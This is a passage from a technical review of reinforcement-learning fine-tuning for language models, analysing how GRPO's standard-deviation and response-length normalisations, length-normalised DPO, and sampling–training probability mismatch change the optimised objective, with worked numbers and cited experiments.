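so by the chain rule GRPO's update is ∇h(p). Davis and Recht (2025) derive this in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* contains another proof. GRPO with large groups therefore maximises the average of 2 · arcsin(√p) over prompts, whereas the same method without the division maximises the average success rate.

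In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticized GRPO for giving extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts, which they called a "question-level difficulty bias". The division that causes this weighting violates assumption 5, that the average update is the gradient of the stated objective, if the objective is the average success rate, but satisfies it if the objective is the arcsine one. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, also drops a division by response length, so their experiments don't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

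### Would anyone choose this objective?

Raising a success rate from 5% to 15% increases the arcsine objective by 0.34, while raising it from 45% to 55% adds only 0.20. A developer might want this extra weight on hard problems, because a model may have the most to learn from problems it almost never solves. But the function is symmetric, so going from 85% to 95% also adds 0.34. As a result, a policy that solves two problems 99% and 61% of the time scores higher than one that solves both 81% of the time, even though the second has the higher average success rate.

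Davis and Recht show that training only on the correct responses, with each prompt's update averaged over them, approximately maximises the average of log p, which gives extra weight only to hard prompts rather than to both hard and easy ones. They see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain success rate, and they don't know why the arcsine would be a good choice. They also think the choice matters less than it seems, because all the functions increase with p. If a policy is flexible enough to solve every problem, doing so is optimal under all of them. The choice matters when a network has to trade performance on one problem against another, or when training stops early.

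It also matters if there is a KL penalty. Because standard GRPO adds the penalty after the division, the effective β is again β times s, here separately for each prompt, and it falls as the policy approaches certainty. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, the intended optimum gives the better response 88% of the time. Under the arcsine objective, the gain from a higher success rate exceeds the cost of the penalty all the way up, so the optimum is 100%. With groups of eight it is about 99.5%. (Both figures assume a correct gradient for the penalty.)

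### Small groups and real problems

The arcsine result applies to large groups. With two or three responses per group, every group that contains both right and wrong answers has the same standard deviation, so the division multiplies all updates by the same constant and GRPO still maximises the plain success rate.

Bay and Yearick calculate that, in groups of eight, a prompt with a 5% success rate produces on average 54% of the update it would produce in a large group, while a prompt with a 50% success rate produces 93%. The harder prompt's figure is low mainly because two thirds of its groups contain no correct response. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore multiplies the harder prompt's weight relative to the easier one's by about 1.3 in groups of eight, compared with 2.3 in large groups.

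They also estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates over 64 attempts per problem. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% contribute 24.7% of the total update with the division and 13.9% without it. With groups of eight, 44% of problems would produce no update in a given step because all eight answers have the same reward. With groups of 64, 17% would still produce none.

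Their training run simulated 6,000 prompts instead of training a language model. Each prompt had a single parameter that set its success rate, with starting values drawn from the Big-Math data. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest averaged a success rate of 99% with division by the standard deviation and 88% without it. Extreme prompts accounted for 17.0% of the update with the division and 14.3% without it, a much smaller difference than in the large-group calculation.

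The simulation confirms the formulas but is weak evidence about language models, because its prompts shared no parameters and training on one could not affect another. Dividing by s, which is never above 0.5, also at least doubles each update at a given learning rate, so larger steps may explain part of the gap in success rates.

### Groups with identical rewards

If all responses in a group get the same reward, the advantages and the standard deviation are both zero, so programs skip the group or add a small constant to the divisor. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that in groups whose rewards differ, the estimated advantages before division are on average too low for prompts with a success rate below 50% and too high for prompts above it. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this error.

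Take a prompt with a 10% success rate and groups of eight. About 43% of groups contain no correct answer. In the rest, the average share of correct answers is 17.6%, so the baseline is too high by 7.6 points. The averages for single responses show where the error comes from:

| Response | True advantage | Average over all groups | Average over mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
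| Wrong | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.17 |

Leaving out all-wrong groups does not affect a correct response's average advantage, because a correct response is never in one. That average is 0.79 instead of 0.90 only because the group mean includes the response's own reward, which multiplies every advantage by 7/8. Leaving out these groups does change the average for a wrong response, because it removes cases where the advantage would have been zero.

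This doesn't contradict the theorem that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, as Yang and colleagues say. The theorem averages over all groups, including those whose advantages are all zero. Those groups add nothing to the sum, so skipping them doesn't change it. In the example, the average update from a mixed group is 1.76 times the average over all groups, but only 57% of groups are mixed, so the two factors cancel.

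The cancellation fails if the program keeps resampling the *same* prompt until it gets a mixed group. The 10% prompt would then count 1.76 times as much, and a 50% prompt only 1.01 times as much. Bay and Yearick's simulation resampled this way in the variant meant to represent *DAPO*, which learned the hardest prompts fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Replacing a skipped prompt with a different one scales up all prompts about equally.

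Yang and colleagues propose a correction that gives more weight to correct answers on hard prompts and to wrong answers on easy ones. A prompt counts as hard if the model scores below its recent average on it. Adding the correction to GRPO raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 49.6% to 52.5% for the 8B version. For the 4B model, the gain on MATH-500 came mostly from the hardest problems. These results suggest that the extra weight helps, but don't show that it works by correcting a bias, since the average gradient for each prompt already pointed in the right direction before the division by s.

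### The case for dividing

The best argument for dividing by s is that it can speed up convergence. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, show that when a prompt's success rate is close to 0 or 1, its gradient changes slowly as the weights move, so a larger step is safe, and dividing by s provides one. They prove a better convergence bound than the one for undivided updates if s, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4, its value at a success rate of 20% or 80%. The proof assumes exact gradients, a simplified policy, one correct answer per question, and prompts whose gradients do not interfere with one another. In their runs, gradients from different prompts were nearly independent at the start but less so by the end.

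Ge and colleagues compared the options in RLVR with groups of eight. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on school mathematics and measured its accuracy on the training problems:

- For the first 100 steps, the division made no difference.
- By step 300, it was ahead by about 3 points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones.
- By step 500, the lead had narrowed but not disappeared.

Dividing by each group's standard deviation did better than dividing by the whole batch's. All versions used AdamW, which largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient, so larger steps overall probably don't explain why the per-group version did better.

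The evidence from a 7-billion-parameter model is mixed. After training on harder problems, the version that divides by the group's standard deviation did best on a separate competition benchmark, but this was a single run. On a training set the model could already mostly solve, three runs of each version showed no clear difference. In the earlier tool-use comparison by Hu and colleagues, dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation did better.

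Ge and colleagues' theory suggests a way to get the speed without changing the objective. Their variant, IS-GRPO, samples prompts with probability proportional to s and then divides by s. The two factors cancel on average, so the average update follows the gradient of the average success rate. In practice, the program has to estimate s from earlier samples. IS-GRPO did slightly better than the version without division in the 7B runs on mostly solved problems.

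### When the outcome is random

The division can also make a model's stated probabilities wrong. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of an event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which should favour honest probabilities.

Suppose an event happens 80% of the time and the model's predictions cluster around 0.8. As a prediction rises, the reward changes at a rate of 1/0.8 = 1.25 if the event happens and −1/0.2 = −5 if it doesn't. The average is 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 5 = 0, so the predictions should stay where they are. But all responses in a group face the same outcome, and the standard deviation of their rewards is four times as large when the event doesn't happen. GRPO divides the advantages by this standard deviation, so the two outcomes push the predictions equally hard in opposite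 directions. The upward push is more frequent, so the net push is proportional to 0.8 − 0.2 and stays positive however high the predictions already are.

Experimental results match this calculation. On simulated data, GRPO pushed the model's predictions to the lowest or highest available value, and the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from real experiments. The gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without. Accuracy was almost the same, 67% and 68%, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

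*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast events, leaves out the division for this reason. It also proves that, with other outcomes and scoring rules, the distortion can flatten predictions or shift probability between outcomes instead of causing overconfidence.

### Groups of two and learned rewards

A learned reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score. In a group of two, the mean is halfway between the scores and the standard deviation is half the gap. The higher-scoring response therefore always gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, as *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) notes, however large or small the gap is.

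After normalization, scores of 2.00 and 2.01 have the same effect as scores of −5 and 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the higher-scoring response 50.2% of the time in the first case and 99.9% in the second. A difference that may be pure error in the reward model thus gets as much weight as a clear human preference. Normalization removes the reward's zero point, as assumption 2 requires, but it also removes the reward's scale, which human comparisons do determine.

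Dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes the objective. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that in groups of two, the reward part of the update depends only on how often one response beats the other. GRPO then maximises a win rate against the policy's own responses instead of an average score. The sigmoid reward discussed earlier also corresponds to a win rate, but it treats a gap of 0.01 as nearly a tie rather than a full win.

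One benefit of ignoring the size of the gap is that a huge reward error can't dominate an update. No advantage in a group of G responses can exceed √(G − 1), which is 1 for two responses and 2.65 for eight, so the division has some of the same effect as capping rewards.

However, it also weakens the KL penalty when the reward model scores responses almost equally. The standard deviation is 0.005 for the gap of 0.01 and 3.5 for the gap of 7. With the penalty in the loss, the effective β is 200 times smaller than the stated β in the first case and 3.5 times larger in the second. Larger groups have the same problem whenever all their scores are close together, as they may be late in training when responses become similar. Adding a large enough constant to the divisor would help. With a constant of 0.1, the gap of 0.01 would produce advantages of ±0.05 and the gap of 7 would produce ±0.97.

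*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of the division when rewards depend on the other responses in the group, as with a bonus for diversity. In a group of two, both responses get the same bonus, so subtracting the mean cancels it, and the division can't restore it. Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to reproduce the spread of answers that people in different countries gave to survey questions. The squared error was 0.197 before training. With groups of two, it rose to 0.491 without the division and 0.508 with it, because the model almost always gave the majority answer. With groups of four, it was 0.181 without the division and 0.207 with it.

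In a simpler task with four possible answers and a diversity bonus, dividing by the standard deviation changed the final policy. With groups of four, the policy should in theory give the best answer 87.5% of the time without the division and 68.6% with it. The model trained with the division reached 69.5%. With groups of six, the predicted rates with and without the division are almost identical.

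Gao and colleagues didn't divide by the standard deviation in their experiments with a learned reward model, so those runs don't show how much harm inflated near-ties cause in RLHF. A weaker effective KL penalty on near-ties could help explain why KL divergence rose quickly under GRPO in Hu and colleagues' chat experiments, but that comparison didn't isolate the effect of the division.

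## Dividing the loss by response length

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the weight of each prompt. Its standard form also divides each response's loss by its number of tokens, which changes the relative weight of responses to the same prompt.

The policy gradient contains no such division. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a response with advantage A contributes

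A · ∇log π(y|x) = Σ_t A · ∇log π(token t | everything before it),

and every token receives the full advantage. Code that averages over the response's T tokens gives each of them A/T instead. Take two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens, both with advantage −1. Averaging pushes each token of the short answer down with a weight of 0.01 and each token of the long one with a weight of only 0.001. Among right answers, the short one gets the stronger push upwards. The policy therefore has a reason to be brief when it is right and long-winded when it is wrong.

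### Three divisors

RLHF implementations combine the token losses of a batch in three main ways. Let ℓ_{i,t} be the contribution of token t in response i to the loss, which in PPO and GRPO is the clipped product of ratio and advantage. The batch has G responses with lengths T_i and average length T_mean.

Mean per response: (1/G) · Σ_i (1/T_i) · Σ_t ℓ_{i,t}

Mean over all tokens: (1/G) · Σ_i (1/T_mean) · Σ_t ℓ_{i,t}

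Fixed constant: (1/G) · Σ_i (1/L) · Σ_t ℓ_{i,t}

Programmers usually write the mean over all tokens as one sum divided by the total token count, which equals G · T_mean. The rules therefore differ only in whether they divide by the response's own length, the average length T_mean, or a constant L such as the maximum allowed length.

Suppose a batch contains the two wrong answers above and two right ones with advantage 1. The average length is 400 tokens, and L is 1,000. Leaving out the common factor 1/G, each token gets this weight:

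| Response | Mean per response | Mean over all tokens | Fixed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.01 | +0.0025 | +0.001 |
| Right, 400 tokens | +0.0025 | +0.0025 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −0.0025 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.0025 | −0.001 |

Dividing the loss by a fixed constant L makes the average update 1/L times the true gradient. This leaves its direction unchanged, so assumption 5 (the average update is the gradient of the stated objective) holds up to a constant factor.

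The mean over all tokens gives the same direction for any single batch, because it also weights all tokens equally. But its divisor changes from batch to batch, so batches with long responses count for less. The effect is negligible when a batch contains thousands of responses, because the average length hardly varies. It is larger if the program computes the mean separately for each prompt's group of responses. A prompt that needs answers of 4,000 tokens then counts a quarter as much as one that needs 1,000.

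The mean per response changes the direction. For a fixed baseline b, its average update is the gradient of

E[(r − b) / T].

With b = 0.5, a right answer scores 0.005 if it has 100 tokens and 0.0005 if it has 1,000. A wrong answer scores −0.005 at 100 tokens and −0.0005 at 1,000, so the policy can raise its score by making wrong answers longer. A baseline normally has no effect on the average gradient because it doesn't depend on the response, but b/T depends on the response's length. A developer would be unlikely to choose this objective on purpose.

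However, the objective doesn't make all responses longer. The advantages for a prompt average to zero, so if length were unrelated to correctness, the pressure to shorten right answers and the pressure to lengthen wrong ones would cancel. Wrong answers get longer only if the policy can behave differently when it is likely to fail, for example by repeatedly checking its work after losing track of the problem.

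### Dr. GRPO and the length of wrong answers

Liu and colleagues described this bias in 2025 and proposed Dr. GRPO, which divides by a fixed constant instead. They examined five open-source PPO implementations (Hugging Face's TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and found that all five divided the loss by response length, although the PPO objective sums over tokens. The practice is older than GRPO, and Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every training text fills a context of the same length, so taking the mean is the same as dividing by a constant.

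DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, gave longer responses as training went on. Many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argue that dividing the loss by response length may have caused part of the increase. Some attempts to reproduce the result used PPO and had a length bias in their code, although PPO's formula has none.

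To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with RLVR, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and no KL penalty. Responses grew longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO as the reward rose. When the reward levelled off, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO's largely stopped. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra pretraining on mathematics showed a similar difference in length.

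Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, but the standard deviation is the same for all responses to a prompt, so dividing by it can't favour a long wrong answer over a short one. It could affect length only indirectly, by giving more weight to prompts with long answers. The division by length is therefore the more likely cause.

### When a batch holds many long failures

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that long responses dominate the batch when tokens are weighted equally. *EviRover* (2026), which trains agents on perception tasks, points out that GRPO's advantages sum to zero across responses but not across tokens. In the example above, the mean per response gives right and wrong answers total weights of +2 and −2, while the mean over all tokens gives them +1.25 and −2.75. Under the mean over all tokens, the longest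 answer has 62.5% of the absolute weight, and the effective number of responses (one divided by the sum of the squared shares) is 2.2 instead of 4.

This imbalance isn't a bias in the sense of assumption 5. Let p be the success rate on a prompt. The right answers contribute ∇p to the gradient of the total probability, and the wrong ones contribute −∇p, because the two probabilities sum to one. So if every right token has one weight and every wrong token another, the average update is still a positive multiple of ∇p. This holds only on average and for fresh samples. In a single batch, a surplus of negative tokens adds noise, and a program that takes several steps on that batch repeats the same noisy update.

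The surplus can matter in practice. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft framework that trains agents together with the software that runs them. He, Zhang and colleagues report that the mean over all tokens can become unstable late in training when a batch contains many long failures. They prefer to average over the tokens of each attempt at a task and then over attempts, which is the mean per response with attempts in place of responses.

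The distinction between attempts and responses matters for agents because the surrounding software may summarise an agent's history or start sub-agents, which splits one attempt into several training samples. In their coding runs, only 36% of attempts remained a single sample. Averaging by sample would give more weight to attempts that were split. In their example, an attempt with 90 of the batch's 280 tokens gets half the total weight because the software split it into three samples.

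He and colleagues tested the rules in RLVR by training Qwen3.5-9B to repair bugs, with software tests providing the reward:

| Advantage computed over | Loss averaged over | Best validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | All tokens | 35.0% |
| Attempts | All tokens | 33.1% |
| Attempts | Each attempt, then attempts | 38.2% |

The last two rows differ only in the averaging. The policy's entropy also grew more slowly in the last run. But the test set had only about 400 tasks, so if the agent tried each task once, every figure has a standard error of about 2.4 points. A five-point gap is suggestive but not conclusive.

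Another comparison for agents favours the opposite rule. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARLArena*, trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on four kinds of task, splitting each attempt into single turns. These are the success rates, with up to four tries per problem on the AIME competitions:

| Task | Mean over all tokens | Mean per response |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 62.4% | 72.6% |
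| WebShop (online shopping) | 57.7% | 51.3% |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 83.9% | 68.7% |
| AIME 2024, with tools | 50.0% | 27.6% |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 30.8% | 21.6% |

The paper concludes that the choice of averaging rule has limited effect, but these differences are large. Wang and colleagues suggest that the mean per response did worst on mathematics because solution lengths vary most there, which makes the weights most uneven. Their result doesn't directly contradict He and colleagues' result, because averaging over single turns differs from averaging over whole attempts.

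*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise that averages over the tokens of right and wrong answers separately. In the earlier example, the right answers average 250 tokens and the wrong ones 550, so each right token gets a weight of +0.004 and each wrong token −0.0018. The totals are again +2 and −2, but tokens in a long wrong answer no longer get less weight than those in a short one. By the argument about ∇p, the rule also keeps the correct direction for each prompt when groups are large.

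They compared the rules in RLVR with two models and two sets of mathematics problems, keeping everything else the same. Each cell gives the average accuracy on six benchmarks at its peak and after the last of 500 steps:

| Model and training problems | Mean per response | Mean over all tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8% → 34.5% | 36.0% → 33.6% | 36.3% → 34.2% |
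| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1% → 31.7% | 35.4% → 32.9% | 34.2% → 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5% → 44.8% | 48.8% → 43.6% | 49.3% → 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1% → 46.1% | 48.4% → 43.5% | 48.8% → 46.4% |

Peak accuracy hardly differs between the three rules, but from peak to last step it fell by an average of 3.7 points with the mean over all tokens, 2.6 with the mean per response and 2.0 with the balanced rule. Huang, Zeng and colleagues expect the mean over all tokens to do better when lengths vary a lot but right and wrong answers have similar lengths, and the mean per response to do better in the opposite case. By their length measurements, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fits the first case and Qwen3-1.7B the second. The final accuracies mostly match this expectation, but on DAPO-17k the mean per response had the higher final accuracy for both models.

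None of these three comparisons included Dr. GRPO's fixed constant. In a large batch, the constant weights tokens almost exactly as the mean over all tokens does, so it would probably share that rule's instability. The least biased rule may therefore not be the most stable.

Some developers choose a rule to suit their task. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, train a model to decide whether to reason briefly or at length. They use the mean over all tokens because the mean per response would weaken learning on long answers, and the model needs long answers for the hardest problems. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, a report on a small mathematics model, write that both rules have length biases and that they prefer the bias of the mean over all tokens. They also avoid a bias that arises before the loss is computed, when a program fills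 each batch with whichever groups finish first and so trains more often on short responses and easy problems.

### Length in the reward itself

An RLHF policy may write longer answers even when the update is unbiased, because the reward model scores them higher. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal et al. (2023) measured how much of RLHF's improvement came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic preferences about dialogue (RLCD).

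They sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bin. Any improvement within a bin cannot come from a shift towards longer bins. To measure quality separately from the reward model, they used simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

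| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of normal PPO over the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of 8 samples from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward that ignored content did about as well as one learned from preferences. Even if the annotators favoured long answers, that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight samples was longer on average than the length-trained model's answers but won less often. The length-only reward also did worse on these two datasets without a KL penalty, with win rates of 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to find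 more natural ways to write at length.

They traced the length preference mainly to the reward models. Always choosing the longer response agreed with the preference data in 56% to 63% of comparisons, but among responses to the same prompt, rewards correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. The reward models had therefore turned a modest tendency in the data into a strong one. They trained with Hugging Face's TRL, one of the libraries in which Liu and colleagues later found the division by length, so the loss may also have affected length, though it would not explain why the reward models scored longer answers higher.

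In PPO, using a stronger KL penalty, rescaled rewards or an explicit length penalty often shortened responses, but it also lowered the reward and sometimes made training fail. Balancing the preference data by length shortened responses on Stack to 148 tokens, and the annotators preferred them to those of normal PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, it reduced the reward model's accuracy to 53%, barely above chance.

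These experiments used small models and are three years old, but length remains a problem in preference data. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes training Qwen3.5-4B on a dataset that included 447 pairs about style. A model could have identified the preferred response in these pairs by length alone, so the training divided each response's log-probability by its length.

### Why DPO sums log-ratios

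That model used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither a reward model nor sampling. It takes the formula for the optimal policy, π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z, and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

Only reward differences between responses to the same prompt affect the Bradley–Terry loss, so the term β · log Z(x), which nobody can compute, cancels. DPO can therefore fit the policy directly to the preferences by minimising

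−log σ( β · log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − β · log(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)) ),

where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. The quantity β · log(π/π_ref) is called the implicit reward. Like the log-probability in the policy gradient, it is a sum over tokens.

A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so it can grow large through length alone. If every token is 1% more likely than under the reference policy, a response of 100 tokens has a log-ratio of about 1, and one of 400 tokens has a log-ratio of about 4. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) cites this growth as the reason DPO often favours needlessly long responses. The LN-DPO variant divides each log-ratio by the response's length. SimPO also averages over tokens but drops the reference policy, so the derivation above does not apply to it.

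Dividing by length breaks the derivation for LN-DPO as well. The term that should cancel becomes β · log Z(x) / T, which differs between responses of different lengths. LN-DPO therefore doesn't aim for the optimal policy of RLHF. If it fits the preferences exactly, the average log-ratio times β equals r(x, y) + c(x), where c(x) depends only on the prompt. Solving for the policy gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( T · (r(x, y) + c(x)) / β ),

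with c(x) chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the optimum of an objective in which the reward applies to each token and so adds up with length.

Suppose people prefer response A to response B 73% of the time, which means a reward difference of 1, and the reference policy produces both equally often. Ordinary DPO with β = 1 trains a policy to produce A 73% of the time, whatever the lengths. With LN-DPO and β = 100, the policy produces A 82% of the time if A has 100 tokens and B has 200, but 77% of the time if A has 200 and B has 100. The preference is the same in both cases, so no single β makes LN-DPO match DPO for all pairs.

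If the people who made the comparisons chose long answers for their length, ordinary DPO will train the model to write long answers. A developer may still want to average in order to ignore that preference, even though doing so departs from the theory.

### What averaging gained

*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models* reports that LN-DPO gives more concise responses, trains more stably and depends less on its settings. The evidence on quality is mixed. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) compares methods on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges chat responses. The table gives raw win rates, which are not corrected for length. The last column adds a regularisation term to the averaged loss:

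| Model | Before training | DPO | Length-normalised DPO | With regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 93.2% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.0% | 91.7% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 58.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% | 81.2% |

Length normalisation alone scored slightly below ordinary DPO on all three models. A judge that favours longer answers would give shorter ones lower scores even if they were equally good, so this result doesn't show that quality fell. On the newer version of the benchmark, correcting for length raised the win rate of length-normalised DPO from 16.5% to 20.2% for Mistral but lowered it from 30.6% to 28.5% for Llama.

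*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports an ablation that added length normalisation to a DPO variant that weights tokens unequally. Scores on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, fell significantly. But the paper notes that the change also lowers the effective β. For a 500-token response, dividing by length has the same effect as dividing β by 500, so an ablation that leaves β unchanged tests length normalisation and a lower effective β together.

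Developers who average over tokens therefore use a much larger β. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses β = 5 for length-normalised DPO with OLMo 2, an open model. In a 500-token response, each token's log-ratio then has a weight of 0.01.

Prignano and colleagues use the same value for Limite 1B, a one-billion-parameter model that solves 94% of the problems on the 2026 AIME. They say averaging keeps the preference signal from favouring either short or long responses. The DPO stage was short, with 140 updates of 128 pairs each. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the chosen responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected ones. Training also included distillation, supervised fine-tuning and three reinforcement learning runs, so the AIME score is weak evidence of how much DPO contributed. In the later reinforcement learning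 runs, the team switched to the mean over all tokens, which gives long responses more total weight.

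## When the sampling and training programs disagree about probabilities

Every update discussed so far depends on token probabilities, and the formulas treat each probability as a single number. Large training systems compute it in two programs, one for sampling and one for training, which give different results even with the same weights. Assumption 4, that samples come from the current policy, then fails even though the algorithm is nominally on-policy.

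### Why there are two programs

*FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement that generating responses can take about 80% of each training step. Developers therefore use an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, which generates one token at a time for many prompts at once. A separate training program, such as FSDP or Megatron, processes the finished responses in parallel and computes the gradients.

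Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew attention to the consequences of the disagreement, which they called rollout–training mismatch. Using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, they found tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and the training program gave 0.

The disagreement starts with rounding. A 16-bit number can't store every result exactly, so the order of operations matters. In BF16, the usual format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Real programs usually add in higher precision, which reduces the differences but doesn't remove them. The sampling and training programs use different kernels (the low-level routines that do the arithmetic), which add numbers in different orders. Even a single kernel may change its order when the number of prompts in a batch changes.

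Inference engines often split each matrix across several graphics processors and add up the partial results, so the number of processors also affects the order of addition. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on competition problems under 12 combinations of processor count and batch size, with a fixed random seed. On average, each problem got 12 different responses.

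Mixture-of-experts models amplify these errors. In each layer, a router sends a token to the few subnetworks, or experts, with the highest scores. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change the choice, and the token then passes through different weights. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that disagreements stayed small in an ordinary model but had a heavy tail in a mixture-of-experts model. The tail grew heavier as the two programs chose different experts in more layers.

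### Small errors over long responses

Errors in the token log-probabilities add up over a response. If each token's log-probability has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the total over T tokens has a standard deviation of 0.01 · √T. That is 0.1 for 100 tokens and 1 for 10,000. The weight used for a 10,000-token response is then typically off by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

The effective sample size measures how much information remains after an exact correction. If the errors are normally distributed with total standard deviation σ, it equals the actual number of samples times e^(−σ²). This factor is 99% at 100 tokens, 37% at 10,000 and 2% at 40,000.

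Errors needn't be independent, though. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) reports a discrepancy of about 0.02 in log probability per token when sampling with weights rounded to 8 bits. On long responses the total reached 8.9, which changes the response's probability by a factor of about 7,000. Independent errors of 0.02 would need roughly 200,000 tokens to add up to that, so either many errors must have had the same sign or a few must have been much larger than the rest.

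Such errors alone can ruin a training run. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes VeXact, an inference engine that reproduces the training program's probabilities bit for bit. In an RLVR experiment with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and one update per batch, the run with vLLM began to deteriorate after step 280. Its score on the 2024 AIME competition fell from 29% to 7%, while the run with VeXact reached 53%.

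PPO's ratio doesn't solve the problem, whichever program supplies the old probability in its denominator. If the training program recomputes that probability, the ratio starts at exactly 1 and doesn't reflect the mismatch, as with the temperature error described earlier. If it uses the value the inference engine recorded, the ratio includes the mismatch, but the clip then treats numerical disagreement as a change in the policy. In a GRPO experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training reward stayed near 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, it fell to about 0.4 with recorded probabilities and eventually to almost zero with recomputed ones. In the run with recomputed probabilities, the estimated KL divergence between the old and new policies stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

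### Reweighting the samples

Yao and colleagues correct for the mismatch by multiplying each token's contribution by p/q, where p is its probability in the training program and q is its probability in the inference engine. Tokens that the engine produces too often then count for less. A few ratios can be very large, so the method, called truncated importance sampling, caps them at a constant C, often 2. Several open-source libraries, including verl and OpenRLHF, adopted it within weeks.

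The cap brings back some of the bias. Suppose the training program gives a token a probability of 10%, the inference engine gives it 1%, and every sample has an advantage of 1. As in the earlier temperature example, the average gradient with respect to the token's log-odds should then be zero:

| Weights | Calculation | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 × 0.9 − 0.99 × 0.1 | −0.090 |
| Exact | 0.01 × 10 × 0.9 − 0.99 × 0.91 × 0.1 | 0 |
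| Capped at 2 | 0.01 × 2 × 0.9 − 0.99 × 0.91 × 0.1 | −0.072 |

The cap leaves 80% of the bias in this example, where the disagreement is unusually large. The method fully corrects a next-token choice if no ratio exceeds 2.

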